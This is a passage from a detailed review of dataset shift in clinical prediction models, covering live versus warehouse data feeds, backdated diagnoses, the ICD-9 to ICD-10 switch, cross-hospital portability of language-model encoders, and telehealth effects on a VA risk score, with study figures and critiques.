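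All the drops in the table therefore come from models that were updated every year. The early version of the study has figures more relevant to a policy that never changes. A random forest trained once on raw inputs from 2001 and 2002 lost about 0.3 in AUROC for death when tested on patients ten years later, and about 0.15 for length of stay. With clinical concepts, a forest trained on 1,982 patients from those two years had an AUROC of 0.744 for deaths in 2012. That is useful, but well below the average of 0.85 that the full study reports for forests retrained on clinical concepts. The small training set and a decade of changes in care may each explain some of the gap, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

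### How random dates hid the problem

Researchers had been publishing models built on MIMIC for years without noticing this problem. A random split puts patients from before and after 2008 in both the training data and the test data. The model trains on thousands of examples in each format, so the test doesn't measure how well it handles a format that was absent or rare in training. The model may even learn from patients treated in 2011 to predict deaths in 2004.

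On raw inputs, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 for predicting death with random dates. When tested year by year on future patients, it averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between years. The drop in the average looks modest because good years before 2008 offset bad ones after it. A hospital relying on the published 0.82 would have had a roughly accurate estimate for several years and then a badly wrong one. With clinical concepts as inputs, the AUROC was 0.86 with random dates and averaged 0.85 in the year-by-year test.

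The random split also made complicated models look better than they would have been in use. GRU-D on raw inputs scored 0.81 under the random split, ten points above logistic regression, but averaged 0.75 on future years.

### Two pipelines for the same patients

A model's inputs can be recorded differently from its training data even when the hospital keeps the same software. Developers usually train on a research copy of the records, which staff have cleaned and completed, but a deployed model uses whatever is in the live system that day. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much this difference reduced one model's performance at University of Michigan Health.

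The model estimates each inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression on 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. All the training data came from a research warehouse, which typically received new entries between one day and one week after staff made them. For live use, the team built a second feed with a delay of under eight hours. The model then scored patients daily from July 2020 to June 2021, except for 10 days when the live system failed to run. No clinician saw the scores, so they could not have affected care.

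After the live year ended, the team created a third dataset by extracting the same 26,864 stays again from the warehouse. This let them separate the effect of the change of year from that of the change of feed, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed together.

| Patients and source | Stays | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse ($W_{19}$) | 25,341 | 0.778 (0.744 to 0.815) | 0.163 |
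| 2020–21, warehouse ($W_{20}$) | 26,864 | 0.783 (0.755 to 0.815) | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed ($L_{20}$) | 26,864 | 0.767 (0.737 to 0.801) | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where an infection counts as 1 and no infection as 0. Lower scores are better.

If $p$ is the model's performance on a dataset, the total gap splits into two parts:

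$$p(W_{19}) - p(L_{20}) = \underbrace{p(W_{19}) - p(W_{20})}_{\text{time}} + \underbrace{p(W_{20}) - p(L_{20})}_{\text{infrastructure}}$$

The time part compares two years through the same warehouse. The infrastructure part compares two records of the same patients on the same days, so real differences between patients cannot contribute to it. For the AUROC, the sum is

$$0.011 = -0.005 + 0.016$$

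The point estimates suggest that the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but that the live feed reduced performance by more than that gain. However, the total gap is small and the intervals overlap heavily. The 95% interval for the total gap, −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero, and Ötles and colleagues say that the infrastructure part is not statistically significant either. The study is better evidence for a method of separating the two causes than for a loss of any particular size.

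On the Brier score, the larger part of the loss is instead attributed to time, at 0.023, compared with 0.003 for infrastructure (signs are reversed so that a positive number still means a loss). The paper's abstract attributes the performance gap primarily to infrastructure, which is true for the AUROC but not for the Brier score, as its results section acknowledges.

Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, which seems generous. Only 0.7% of patients in the live year caught the infection, so a model that gave everyone zero risk would have had a Brier score of 0.007. A score of 0.189 means that typical predictions for uninfected patients were around 40%. The team scored each stay by its highest daily risk, which raises the predictions, but they plainly can't be used as probabilities. The worse Brier score mostly shows that they had drifted even higher.

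That drift matters for a policy with a fixed alert threshold, which the team set at the 95th percentile of scores from 2018–19. Positive predictive value fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, even though the infection had become slightly more common, which alone would have raised the value. The model also correctly left a smaller share of uninfected patients unflagged.

The time part reflects changes in the hospital's wards as well as its patients. During the pandemic the hospital opened new COVID-19 units and moved patients around, and the model uses ward locations as inputs. Between the two years, 116 of the 8,070 inputs changed significantly in frequency, including 30 locations. Some of these changes reflect different patients, while others reflect the same kind of patient recorded under a new location code. The three-dataset design cannot separate the two because both kinds of change appear in the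 warehouse.

### Where the two records disagreed

The team compared the two records of each patient input by input. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed between the feeds on at least one patient-day, but only 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The risk scores from the two feeds had a correlation of 0.9. In 46 stays, the two scores were more than 0.5 apart, and 41 of those stays included many days on which the live system had failed to run. Failed runs are easier to notice than the other disagreements, because no score appears.

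To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers took the live data for July to December 2020 and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the warehouse version. The starting AUROC was 0.769. Replacing the patients' medication history raised it to 0.787, current medications to 0.774, and ward locations to 0.772. Replacing the vital signs lowered it to 0.766. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes, so only the gain from medication history is large enough to take seriously.

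It is also the oddest, because a patient's past medications should be settled facts. But the live system had to take older entries from the warehouse and use the live tables for entries that had not reached it yet. The program also had to identify earlier inpatient stays from a patient-class code that staff can revise later.

Ötles and colleagues trace the disagreements to two sources. One was their own code. The record software passed identical ward locations to both feeds, but the feeds processed them differently. The team could fix this by using the same program for both. The other was that hospital records keep changing after they are first entered. Doctors alter the start and end dates of a drug as the treatment plan changes, a laboratory test can get a new name when a first result leads to further tests, and the flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result.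 The warehouse holds the final version of each record, which did not yet exist when the model ran.

For such entries, they recommend inputs that seldom change. They replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel or update, with records of the doses nurses had given. These records arrive later but are more stable.

### Training on information that came later

The Michigan gap was small, partly because the team had designed the live feed carefully. An experiment in *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the loss can get. The paper describes software that stores both when each event in a hospital record happened and when the information became available. In one example from MIMIC, a lung-fluid result became available about 61 days after the sample was collected. A model that selects entries by the time of the event would use that result about two months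 before it was available.

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to predict, six hours after admission, which patients would die in hospital or within a day of leaving. Their data covered 131,007 MIMIC patients who had stayed at least three days, and they prepared it under different rules. The strict rule allowed only information available at the six-hour mark. Another rule dated every diagnosis from the stay to the moment of admission, a tempting shortcut because the diagnosis table doesn't record when each diagnosis was made.

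| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Available information only | 0.642 |
| Available information only | Available information only | 0.829 |

A developer who backdated the diagnoses throughout would report an AUROC of 0.965 but get 0.642 in use. The model presumably relied on diagnoses that doctors make late in a fatal illness, and these fields are empty at six hours. Its weights on the other inputs were wrong for patients without those diagnoses, much as in the earlier example of an input that vanishes. The remaining information could support an AUROC of 0.829, so 0.188 of the loss came from training on the wrong version of the record.

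Ordinary delays did far less harm. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on entries selected by event time, which let it see laboratory results a few hours early but no backdated diagnoses. Its AUROC on strictly available data was within 0.012 of the best model's, which fits the small gap in Michigan. However, the study was a reconstruction from old records with a simple model, and nobody ran any of these versions in a hospital.

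### Do newer models survive a change of system?

Developers build many recent health-record models by pretraining on millions of unlabelled records, then training a small predictor on top for each task. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) cites earlier findings that such models are more robust to dataset shift and adapt well to new hospitals with further training. But many of them still use a fixed list of codes and cannot read any code that is not on it.

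Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, show how severe a mismatch in medical codes can be. They applied CLMBR-T-Base, a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patient records, to the UK Biobank, a British research collection. They could match only 7,969 of the 50,702 codes in the British data (16%) to the model's list, and these covered a quarter of the recorded events.

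The alternative is to replace each code with its description in words and give the text to a general language model. Items 211 and 220045 would then both read "heart rate". On the British data, the text-based model had an average AUROC of 0.751, against 0.736 for the Stanford model. When Hegselmann and colleagues restricted the text to the 16% of codes that the Stanford model could also use, the text-based model scored 0.743, so about half the advantage came from the extra codes.

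The missing 84% made surprisingly little difference, probably because the researchers trained new predictors on British patients for both models, and these could adapt to the remaining codes. A fixed policy isn't retrained, so it lacks this advantage. The same caveat applies to the results of Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), who compared text-based and code-based models on seven datasets in English, Dutch and German in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*. When trained on all seven datasets together, the best text-based model averaged 0.788 and the best code-based model 0.774. But when they moved models to a new dataset and retrained them on 10% of its data, neither approach was consistently better.

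A tougher test is to train a predictor at one hospital and use it unchanged at another. In *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with intensive care records. In their method, a language model writes a short summary of a patient's last 48 hours, a second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, and a conventional predictor uses those numbers. They trained predictors in Boston or in Bern and tested them on a third hospital system.

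| Input to the predictor | AUROC for death, trained at the third site | Trained in Bern | Trained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly values, gaps filled by carrying the last one forward | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TimesFM, a general model for numerical series | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Language-model summary | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Performance with the conventional hourly values, which are close to what the Boston models used, fell to chance. Summaries did much better but still lost 0.17, a serious decline from the expected 0.89. Summarising may not be what helped in predicting deaths, because a version that put the values into a fixed text template scored 0.72 and 0.71, but summaries did help over a wider set of tasks. When Ji and colleagues gave the second model the full unsummarised text, it often ranked first within one hospital but mostly last between hospitals, perhaps because the full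 text preserves so many local habits.

*EpiScreen* (2026) reports a similar contrast in detecting epilepsy from hospital records. A model built on predefined patient features and trained in Minnesota had an AUC of 0.498 on Boston data, no better than chance. A language model trained on the same Minnesota patients scored 0.867 in Boston, down from about 0.99 in Minnesota.

All of this evidence comes from changes of hospital, where the patients, equipment and treatment differ along with the records, so we can't tell from it how much of a 0.17 loss a change of software alone would cause. Public data allow a direct test. MIMIC's older edition contains patients from both CareVue and MetaVision, and Nestor and colleagues point out that anyone can separate the two groups by item number without knowing the true dates.

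Written descriptions should help most when the new system gives an old measurement a new ID number but keeps a recognisable name. The automatic grouping in Boston also relied on written descriptions, with mixed results, though today's language models are far better at matching them. Descriptions don't help in this way when the name stays the same but the meaning changes, as with the more sensitive troponin test.

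## The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes

The United States switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015, and the change took effect almost at once. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) found that 99.8% of diagnoses in private insurance claims for that month used the new codes. Patients' health doesn't change overnight, so if a diagnosis became much more or less common between September and October, the likely cause is the change in how diagnoses were recorded.

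### How the two code systems differ

According to the official translation guide, CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), ICD-9-CM has about 14,500 codes and ICD-10-CM about 70,000. Most of the extra codes add detail. ICD-9 has separate codes for stress fractures of a few bones and one code, 733.95, for all the others, so nobody can tell from that code which bone broke. ICD-10 has codes for all the likely sites. In a few places ICD-9 is more detailed. It has seven codes for a primary tuberculosis infection, depending on how the laboratory confirmed it, while ICD-10 has one.

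Some ICD-10 chapters classify conditions on a different basis from ICD-9. For spotting (light bleeding) in pregnancy, the ICD-9 code depends on whether the woman gave birth during that episode of care, while the ICD-10 code depends on the trimester, so neither code can be worked out from the other.

The two systems also group diagnoses differently. Severe sepsis with septic shock takes two codes in ICD-9 (995.92 and 785.52) and one in ICD-10 (R65.21). If a model uses the number of diagnoses to estimate how ill a patient is, the same patient will look slightly healthier after the switch.

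### What the official maps do

The General Equivalence Mappings are two tables, one from ICD-9 to ICD-10 and one from ICD-10 to ICD-9. Each row pairs a code with a plausible counterpart in the other system. Flags mark approximate matches, codes with no counterpart, and codes whose meaning takes several codes together to express in the other system.

ICD-9 code 599.72 is for microscopic hematuria, blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope. The map lists three ICD-10 codes for it: benign essential, asymptomatic, and other. The right one depends on details in the patient's chart that the old code didn't record. Software that needs a single code has to pick one by rule, so all earlier patients get the same new code, while doctors divide new patients among the three. CDC warns that the maps "are not crosswalks" and leaves the choice to the user.

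Exact matches are a minority. Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024), in *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, found an identical partner for 24.3% of ICD-9 diagnosis codes but only about 5% of ICD-10 codes. These are the same 3,500 or so pairs, divided by two very different totals. (Ellis and colleagues give 5% as the share of ICD-9 codes that map one to one, which looks like the figure for the other direction.)

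Codes with matching names can cover different conditions in the two systems. Both have a code for candida infections of "other" urogenital sites, but the ICD-9 code includes infections of the bladder and urethra, which have their own code in ICD-10. "Other" covers whatever lacks its own code, so adding a more specific code narrows the category.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) advised coders to work from the medical record and the code book rather than the maps. A 2014 record translated by software and a 2016 record coded by a person directly in ICD-10 can therefore have different codes for the same condition, depending on how much detail the doctor wrote down, the coder's habits and what insurers pay for.

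### Opioid diagnoses before and after

Moore and Barrett (2017), in *Case Study*, followed opioid-related hospital stays through the switch, using records of patients aged 25 and over in Colorado, Kentucky and Minnesota. Professional coders matched 20 old codes to 100 new ones, but only a quarter of the new codes appeared in the first year of data.

Opioid-related stays rose 18.3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2015. They had been rising by 6.7% a quarter before that and rose by 3.1% a quarter afterwards, so the growing epidemic explains part of the jump. If the earlier growth had continued, the switch would account for a rise of about 11%. The jump was 2.2% among patients aged 25 to 44 and 55.7% among those aged 65 and over.

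| Type of diagnosis | Stays, July–September 2015 | Stays, October–December 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence or unspecified use | 5,760 | 6,989 | +21.3% |
| Adverse effects of opioids | 1,870 | 3,000 | +60.4% |
| Abuse | 1,746 | 1,322 | −24.3% |
| Poisoning | 986 | 885 | −10.2% |

A model that used "abuse" and "adverse effects" as separate inputs would have received far fewer abuse codes and far more adverse-effect codes within three months. Recorded adverse effects may have risen because the ICD-9 codes for them belonged to a supplementary list of external causes, which coders could easily leave out.

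ICD-10 also introduced codes for opioid "use" that is neither abuse nor dependence, which had no equivalent in ICD-9. Moore and Barrett write that these codes do not account for the rise in the first row of the table. They are right about older patients but, judging by their own counts, seem to be wrong about the youngest group. That group's stays rose by 284, and the most common "use" code alone appeared in 293 stays. Some of the patients given that code may have been coded as abuse cases under ICD-9.

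### One in six categories jumped

Few models use 70,000 codes separately. Most rely on software that sorts codes into a few hundred categories, and the makers of that software had to decide where each new code belonged. Ellis and colleagues measured the results in the claims of more than 18 million privately insured people under 65, children included, from 2010 to 2017. For each category they fitted the monthly rate of patients as

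$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3 A_t t + m_t$$

where $A_t$ is 0 before October 2015 and 1 from then on, and $m_t$ adjusts for the calendar month. The terms with $A_t$ allow the line to jump at the switch and to change slope afterwards.

They applied this to three grouping systems. None of the World Health Organization's 19 broad disease chapters jumped by as much as 20%, which suggests that people's health and the overall amount of coding were steady. In the system that the US health department uses to distribute money among insurers, 20 of 127 categories (15.7%) jumped by at least 20%. In a system from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), 46 of 282 categories (16.3%) did.

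The largest changes they investigated were in the health department's system:

| Category | Patients per 10,000, September 2015 | Immediate change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% | The category now included a milder type of heart attack |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.52 | +92.4% | New codes join diabetes with high or low blood sugar |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.77 | −19.1% | The same new codes moved patients out |
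| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.17 | −54.5% | Breech position and earlier caesareans no longer counted |

The first diabetes row gained about 25 patients per 10,000 and the second lost about 22, as one would expect if the same people had moved from the second to the first. Under ICD-9, a patient coded separately for diabetes and for low blood sugar didn't necessarily count as having a complication. Under ICD-10, a single code covers both, and the software classifies it as a complication. A model trained on ICD-9 data would now apply the risk of complicated diabetes to many milder cases.

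The heart attack and diabetes categories did not jump in the AHRQ system, which had always included the milder heart attacks, but some pregnancy categories jumped sharply. Two models given identical claims could therefore become less accurate for different conditions because they used different grouping software. AHRQ has since revised its categories for ICD-10.

Some changes appeared only in 2017, when coders took up new codes they had hardly used in 2015 and 2016. By December 2017, 23.6% of the health department's categories and 21.6% of AHRQ's differed by at least 20% from the levels projected from the old trend. Refitting a model in early 2016 would have missed some of these changes. Some of the later drift may reflect real changes in illness rather than coding, since a straight line is a crude forecast over two years. Ellis and colleagues also did not test any prediction models.

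### The same switch at different hospitals

Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset*, looked for jumps in the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They first grouped the codes into clusters, placing two codes in the same cluster if the official maps connect them, directly or through other codes. If coders had only replaced old codes with their listed equivalents, the total for each cluster would not have jumped at the switch.

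For each common cluster, the team trained a neural network to predict the next week's count from the previous 12 weeks and 860 other series, including visits, laboratory tests and prescriptions. The extra series help distinguish changes in recording from changes in illness. If prescriptions for a disease stay level while its codes double, the coding has probably changed. They divided each prediction error by the standard deviation of the errors up to September 2015 and called a result above 4 aberrant.

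In the first week after the switch, 323 of 687 clusters (47.0%) were aberrant. That count may be somewhat high, because the standard deviation came from the networks' training data, where errors tend to be small. But human reviewers' judgements of 98 of the clusters agreed well with the method (AUROC 0.936). Over the following year, the median score was 3.94. The paper concludes that more than half the clusters shifted dramatically, but a median of 3.94 means that slightly fewer than half exceeded its cutoff of 4.

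Nelson and colleagues also compared how often each Veterans Affairs site used a cluster in the years before and after the switch. For the 20 clusters that changed most, the ratio of use after the switch to use before it varied widely from site to site. Differences between sites in how common a disease is can't explain this, because each site was compared with itself. The team does not identify the cause, but a correction based on national totals would have been wrong at many sites.

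### Sepsis models that had never seen the new codes

The fullest test of how the switch affected fixed models is *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT. It used the newer edition of MIMIC, with about 50,000 intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. This edition leaves out patients from the old CareVue software, so the replacement of that system does not confound the results.

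Dascena and Epic sell sepsis alerts but do not publish the models, so the team built its own from the companies' known lists of inputs. The Dascena list has age and six vital signs. The Epic list has more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, drug orders and chronic illnesses, and the team took nine of the illnesses from ICD codes. For each list, the team trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours of a stay in order, to predict sepsis six hours ahead. It trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and then kept them fixed. It also trained versions of the Epic-style models without the ICD codes.

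| Inputs | Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dascena-style | Recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena-style | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Epic-style | Recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-style | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic-style, no ICD codes | Recurrent network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
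| Epic-style, no ICD codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The recurrent network's AUROC fell by 0.204, almost to chance, with diagnosis codes among its inputs, and by 0.045 without them. Leaving the codes out had lowered its initial AUROC by only 0.013. These figures are averages over three runs.

Logistic regression declined about as much without the codes (0.082) as with them (0.080). The switch was therefore a major cause of the decline only in the network, although Yang and colleagues conclude this about the Epic-style models in general. Something else caused the logistic regression's decline, and probably also the 0.045 that the network lost without the codes.

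The models' designs may explain why the same codes ruined the network but barely affected the logistic regression. In a logistic regression, a missing code removes a fixed amount from the score, and here the amounts were apparently small. The network rescales each patient-level input by how much it varied in training. If the ICD-10 codes had their own columns, those columns were 0 for every training patient, and dividing by a spread of almost nothing would turn the first 1 into an enormous number. This explanation is a guess from the published design, and the team did not test it.

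Yang and colleagues also say that the codes did not improve overall performance. When they split patients at random regardless of date, this held for the network, which scored 0.787 with codes and 0.783 without. But the codes seem to have helped logistic regression, which scored 0.724 with them and 0.669 without. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and three runs are too few to conclude much from the odd 0.669.

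The team points to a drop in laboratory sampling to explain the rest of the decline. Staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of a stay, with most of the drop during the day. Between the first and last periods, screening tests for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86% and blood cultures by 16%, while antibiotic use hardly changed. The study dates sepsis partly by when doctors order such samples, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours into the stay to 12. A patient could be just as ill at hour 9 as before and still be counted as a later case. Clinicians told the team that hospital acquisitions had brought in different patients and might have changed sampling habits, so some of the change may be real.

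The later onset probably changed the inputs too. Each model received up to 24 hours of data ending six hours before onset, with zeros for any hours before the patient arrived. Onset at hour 9 leaves 3 hours of real data, and onset at hour 12 leaves 6. Patients without sepsis got a random cut-off time in their stay, which would usually leave more data. A model could have learned that a nearly empty record means sepsis, and that clue would have weakened as onset moved later. This would affect all six versions in the table, including those with only vital signs and age.

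These were imitations, so the results are only weak evidence of how the commercial products performed. The experiment also didn't include any retraining a hospital might do.

### Heart-failure and stroke models with translated codes

Codes a model has never seen are easy to notice after the switch to ICD-10, because the old codes disappear and the new ones appear on a known date. A translation table can convert the new codes into ones the model can process, but it does not help when a familiar code now covers different patients.

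*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) comes close to isolating this second problem. The study used insurance claims of people with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure or stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead. Before training, every ICD-9 code was translated into ICD-10 with the official maps and cut to its first three characters, which left about 1,500 broad codes. The frequency of several codes still jumped in October 2015. The code for chronic ischaemic heart disease, for example, became about twice as common.

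The monthly AUROC of a model trained on patients up to the end of 2013 declined slowly, then fell fastest from October to December 2015. The timing suggests that the switch harmed performance even after the codes were translated. But patients had about 18 visits on record, and nearly all the visits of someone scored in October 2015 would have been recorded under the old codes. Either the model relied heavily on the latest visits or something else contributed. The team also identified heart failure and stroke from diagnosis codes, so the recording of the outcome changed too.

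Their remedy gives each old patient $i$ a weight $w_i$, chosen so that the weighted code frequencies match those after the switch. If $n_{ik}$ is the number of patient $i$'s visits with code $k$, and $d_k$ is that code's share of all codes recorded for the new patients, the weights should give

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i n_{ik}}{\sum_k \sum_i w_i n_{ik}} \approx d_k$$

A second term does the same for a neural network's summary of each patient's visits. The model then trains on the old patients, and those with larger weights count more. Computing the weights requires three months of new records but not their outcomes, so the method is practical soon after a switch.

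Lee and colleagues tested reweighting with six kinds of neural network on patients from 2016 onwards. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value over all alert thresholds. Half the patients were cases, so chance performance is 0.5. Reweighting improved the score every time, but only by 0.002 to 0.020. The largest gain in predicting heart failure a year ahead was from 0.578 to 0.596, which is still not far above chance.

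Reweighting should produce only small gains, because it changes how often each code appears in training, $P(X)$, but the model still learns what each code implies, $P(Y \mid X)$, from old patients. If the code for complicated diabetes now includes milder cases, a model trained on reweighted data will still associate it with the more severe disease of the old patients.

The old records were still useful for training after the switch. A model trained only on the three months after the switch predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUROC of 0.582, compared with 0.660 for a model trained on several years of reweighted older data. No model was trained on the older data without reweighting, so it is unclear how much the reweighting contributed.

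### The same code at different sites

The same code can also mean different things in different places at the same time. *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia* (Spoto, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.0 million hospital stays from 2016 to 2018 in which Medicare patients had a dementia code. Nationally, more than 75% of these stays had a non-specific code such as "unspecified dementia". Across states, the share of patients with an Alzheimer's code ranged from 42.1% to 59.3%, and the share with a vascular dementia code ranged from 6.4% to 15.8%.

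The team also studied how a patient's codes changed from one stay to the next, and often found a vague code replacing a specific one. They suggest that record software is partly responsible, because it makes carrying an old code forward the easiest option. They also compared each state's pattern with the national one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Florida scored 1.00 and Montana 0.77. Differences in patient numbers may exaggerate the contrast, since Montana has few patients and Florida has so many that it helps set the national pattern. Nobody re-examined the patients, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from coding and how much from different rates of disease or access to specialists. But a model trained where an Alzheimer's code usually follows a specialist's assessment will probably be too confident in places where it usually doesn't.

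CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, proposes a correction. The index $S_i$ scores the reliability of one patient's record as the average of six parts: how specific the codes are, how stable they are between visits, how varied they are, whether they come from a suitable clinic, whether the drugs match the diagnosis, and whether the disease progresses consistently. The method then adjusts the predicted risk $\hat y$:

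$$\hat y_{\text{new}} = \hat y\left[1 + \alpha\,\frac{S_i - S_{\text{ref}}}{S_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

Here $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the average score in a reference population. Setting $\alpha$ requires known outcomes once for each disease, but CLAI intends the formula to work at new sites without them. On 3,550 synthetic datasets covering six conditions, the formula improved predictions for all six. For dementia, the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value with the share of cases found, rose by 34.9%. The group acknowledges that it still has to test the formula on real patients.

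With the value CLAI found best for dementia, $\alpha = 2.5$, the formula halves a patient's predicted risk if their record is 20% below the reference, and makes it negative if the record is more than 40% below, unless the software sets a floor. A poor record is a good reason to be less certain about a patient's risk, but not necessarily to think the patient is healthier. Spoto and colleagues describe missed diagnosis as a bigger problem in dementia than ambiguous diagnosis, and found the most unusual coding patterns in counties with more rural, poor, Black or Hispanic patients. Lowering the predicted risk of people with poor records could cause doctors to miss more diagnoses.

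### Yearly updates and ICD-11

ICD-10-CM itself changes every year on 1 October. The 2017 update added, revised or deleted some 65 codes for mental health conditions alone, according to Psychiatric News' *Changes to ICD-10-CM Codes for DSM-5* (2017), and everyone had to use the new list. The text of CDC's guide describes two possible translations for microscopic hematuria, but the example beside it lists three, probably because an earlier update split one of the codes after the text was written. The 2018 maps omit any code created after them.

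A yearly update attracts much less attention than the 2015 switch did. It also affects far fewer codes, so a model's average performance may barely change even if its predictions get worse for patients with one disease.

The World Health Organization's next revision, ICD-11, took effect internationally in January 2022, but American hospitals still record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM. Nelson and colleagues expect the United States to switch eventually and recommend planning for the same coding inconsistencies.

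## Remote visits and AI-written notes

The move to telephone and video visits in 2020 came with almost no warning, unlike the switch to ICD-10. It changed which measurements people took as well as how staff labelled them. The text of the record is now also changing, more gradually, as doctors adopt AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a recording of the visit.

### What a remote visit leaves out

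A patient with heart failure might see a doctor every three months. At the clinic, a nurse measures pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, the doctor may send the patient for blood tests in the same building, and the clinic bills for an office visit. If the appointment is by telephone, the record gets a telephone consultation code and usually no vital signs. Blood tests then need a separate trip, so some never happen.

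A risk model can misinterpret this record in several ways. If it counts office visits, the patient seems to need less care than before. If it learned from older data that patients without blood tests are mostly healthy, the missing tests lower the predicted risk, although the patient may just have stayed at home. If it fills in missing vital signs with normal values, it treats the patient as if those signs had been measured and were normal.

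Remote visits change how patient data is recorded, but in 2020 people also put off hospital care, and some caught COVID-19. Any of these could have caused a model's performance to decline that year.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates a Care Assessment Needs score for more than five million primary care patients. The score ranks them by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days, and staff use it to plan services and choose patients for extra support. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested a version trained on 2016 data. They used the original weights to recalculate the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked the outcomes the following March. They had 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans.

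The model is a logistic regression, but staff see a percentile from 0 to 99 instead of its estimated risk. Several VA programmes treat 90 and above as high risk, which flags about one veteran in ten every year. A recording change can therefore affect who gets flagged only if it changes how patients rank by estimated risk.

Positive predictive value at this threshold fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without the outcome whom the score flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Because the population was so large, that small rise meant 18,288 more false positives. The AUROC stayed stable, and the score classified 89.9% of veterans correctly in both years.

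Calibration got worse, especially among the patients with the highest predicted risks. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so by 2020 the predicted risks were about a quarter too high on average.

Kolla and colleagues also compared the model's inputs over time. Nineteen had shifted markedly by 2020, mostly after December 2019. They included telephone consultations, office visits, hospital admissions, two common blood tests (albumin and urea nitrogen), pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate. Diagnoses and prescriptions hardly changed. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, who co-wrote the study, attributes the shifts to fewer in-person visits, more telehealth and fewer laboratory tests, but also to patients with milder illness staying at home.

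### An unknown pulse counts as normal

The score's input list groups missing vital signs with measured values. For the most recent pulse from the past year, one group is "60 to <90 or unknown". The list puts an unknown systolic blood pressure with readings from 110 to 139, and an unknown breathing rate with 18 or 19 breaths a minute. A veteran who had only telephone visits for a year would get the same points for pulse as one with a measured pulse of 72.

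A made-up case gives a sense of the possible error. Suppose that a pulse of 90 or more, a breathing rate of 20 or more and a blood pressure of 160 or more each multiply the odds of the outcome by 1.2, compared with the group that includes "unknown". A patient with all three and a predicted risk of 10% would drop to about 6% if nobody took the measurements:

$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{1.2^3} \approx 0.064, \qquad \frac{0.064}{1+0.064} \approx 6\%$$

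That could easily move someone out of the top tenth. But a single in-person visit within the year would fill in all three values, so a few remote visits would not cause this error. Patients who had no in-person visits that year are most at risk.

The score handles blood tests differently. It has a separate group for "no result", so a missing albumin test isn't treated as a normal one. However, the model learned the weight for "no result" from 2016 data, when a missing test was more likely to mean that no doctor had seen a reason to order it.

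### What lowered the positive predictive value

These input faults could plausibly explain the score's decline, but the evidence is weak. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on 2016 data, first without any of the suspect inputs and then leaving out one type at a time. The decline was no smaller on any measure. By contrast, removing the diagnosis codes from the imitation Epic sepsis network had prevented most of its decline. In their abstract, Kolla and colleagues nevertheless call demographic, utilisation and laboratory variables significant contributors to the drift.

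The paper also names a simpler cause, the fall in the outcome rate, and its published figures are enough to work out how much this explains. Positive predictive value depends on three quantities:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{outcome rate}}{\text{share flagged}}$$

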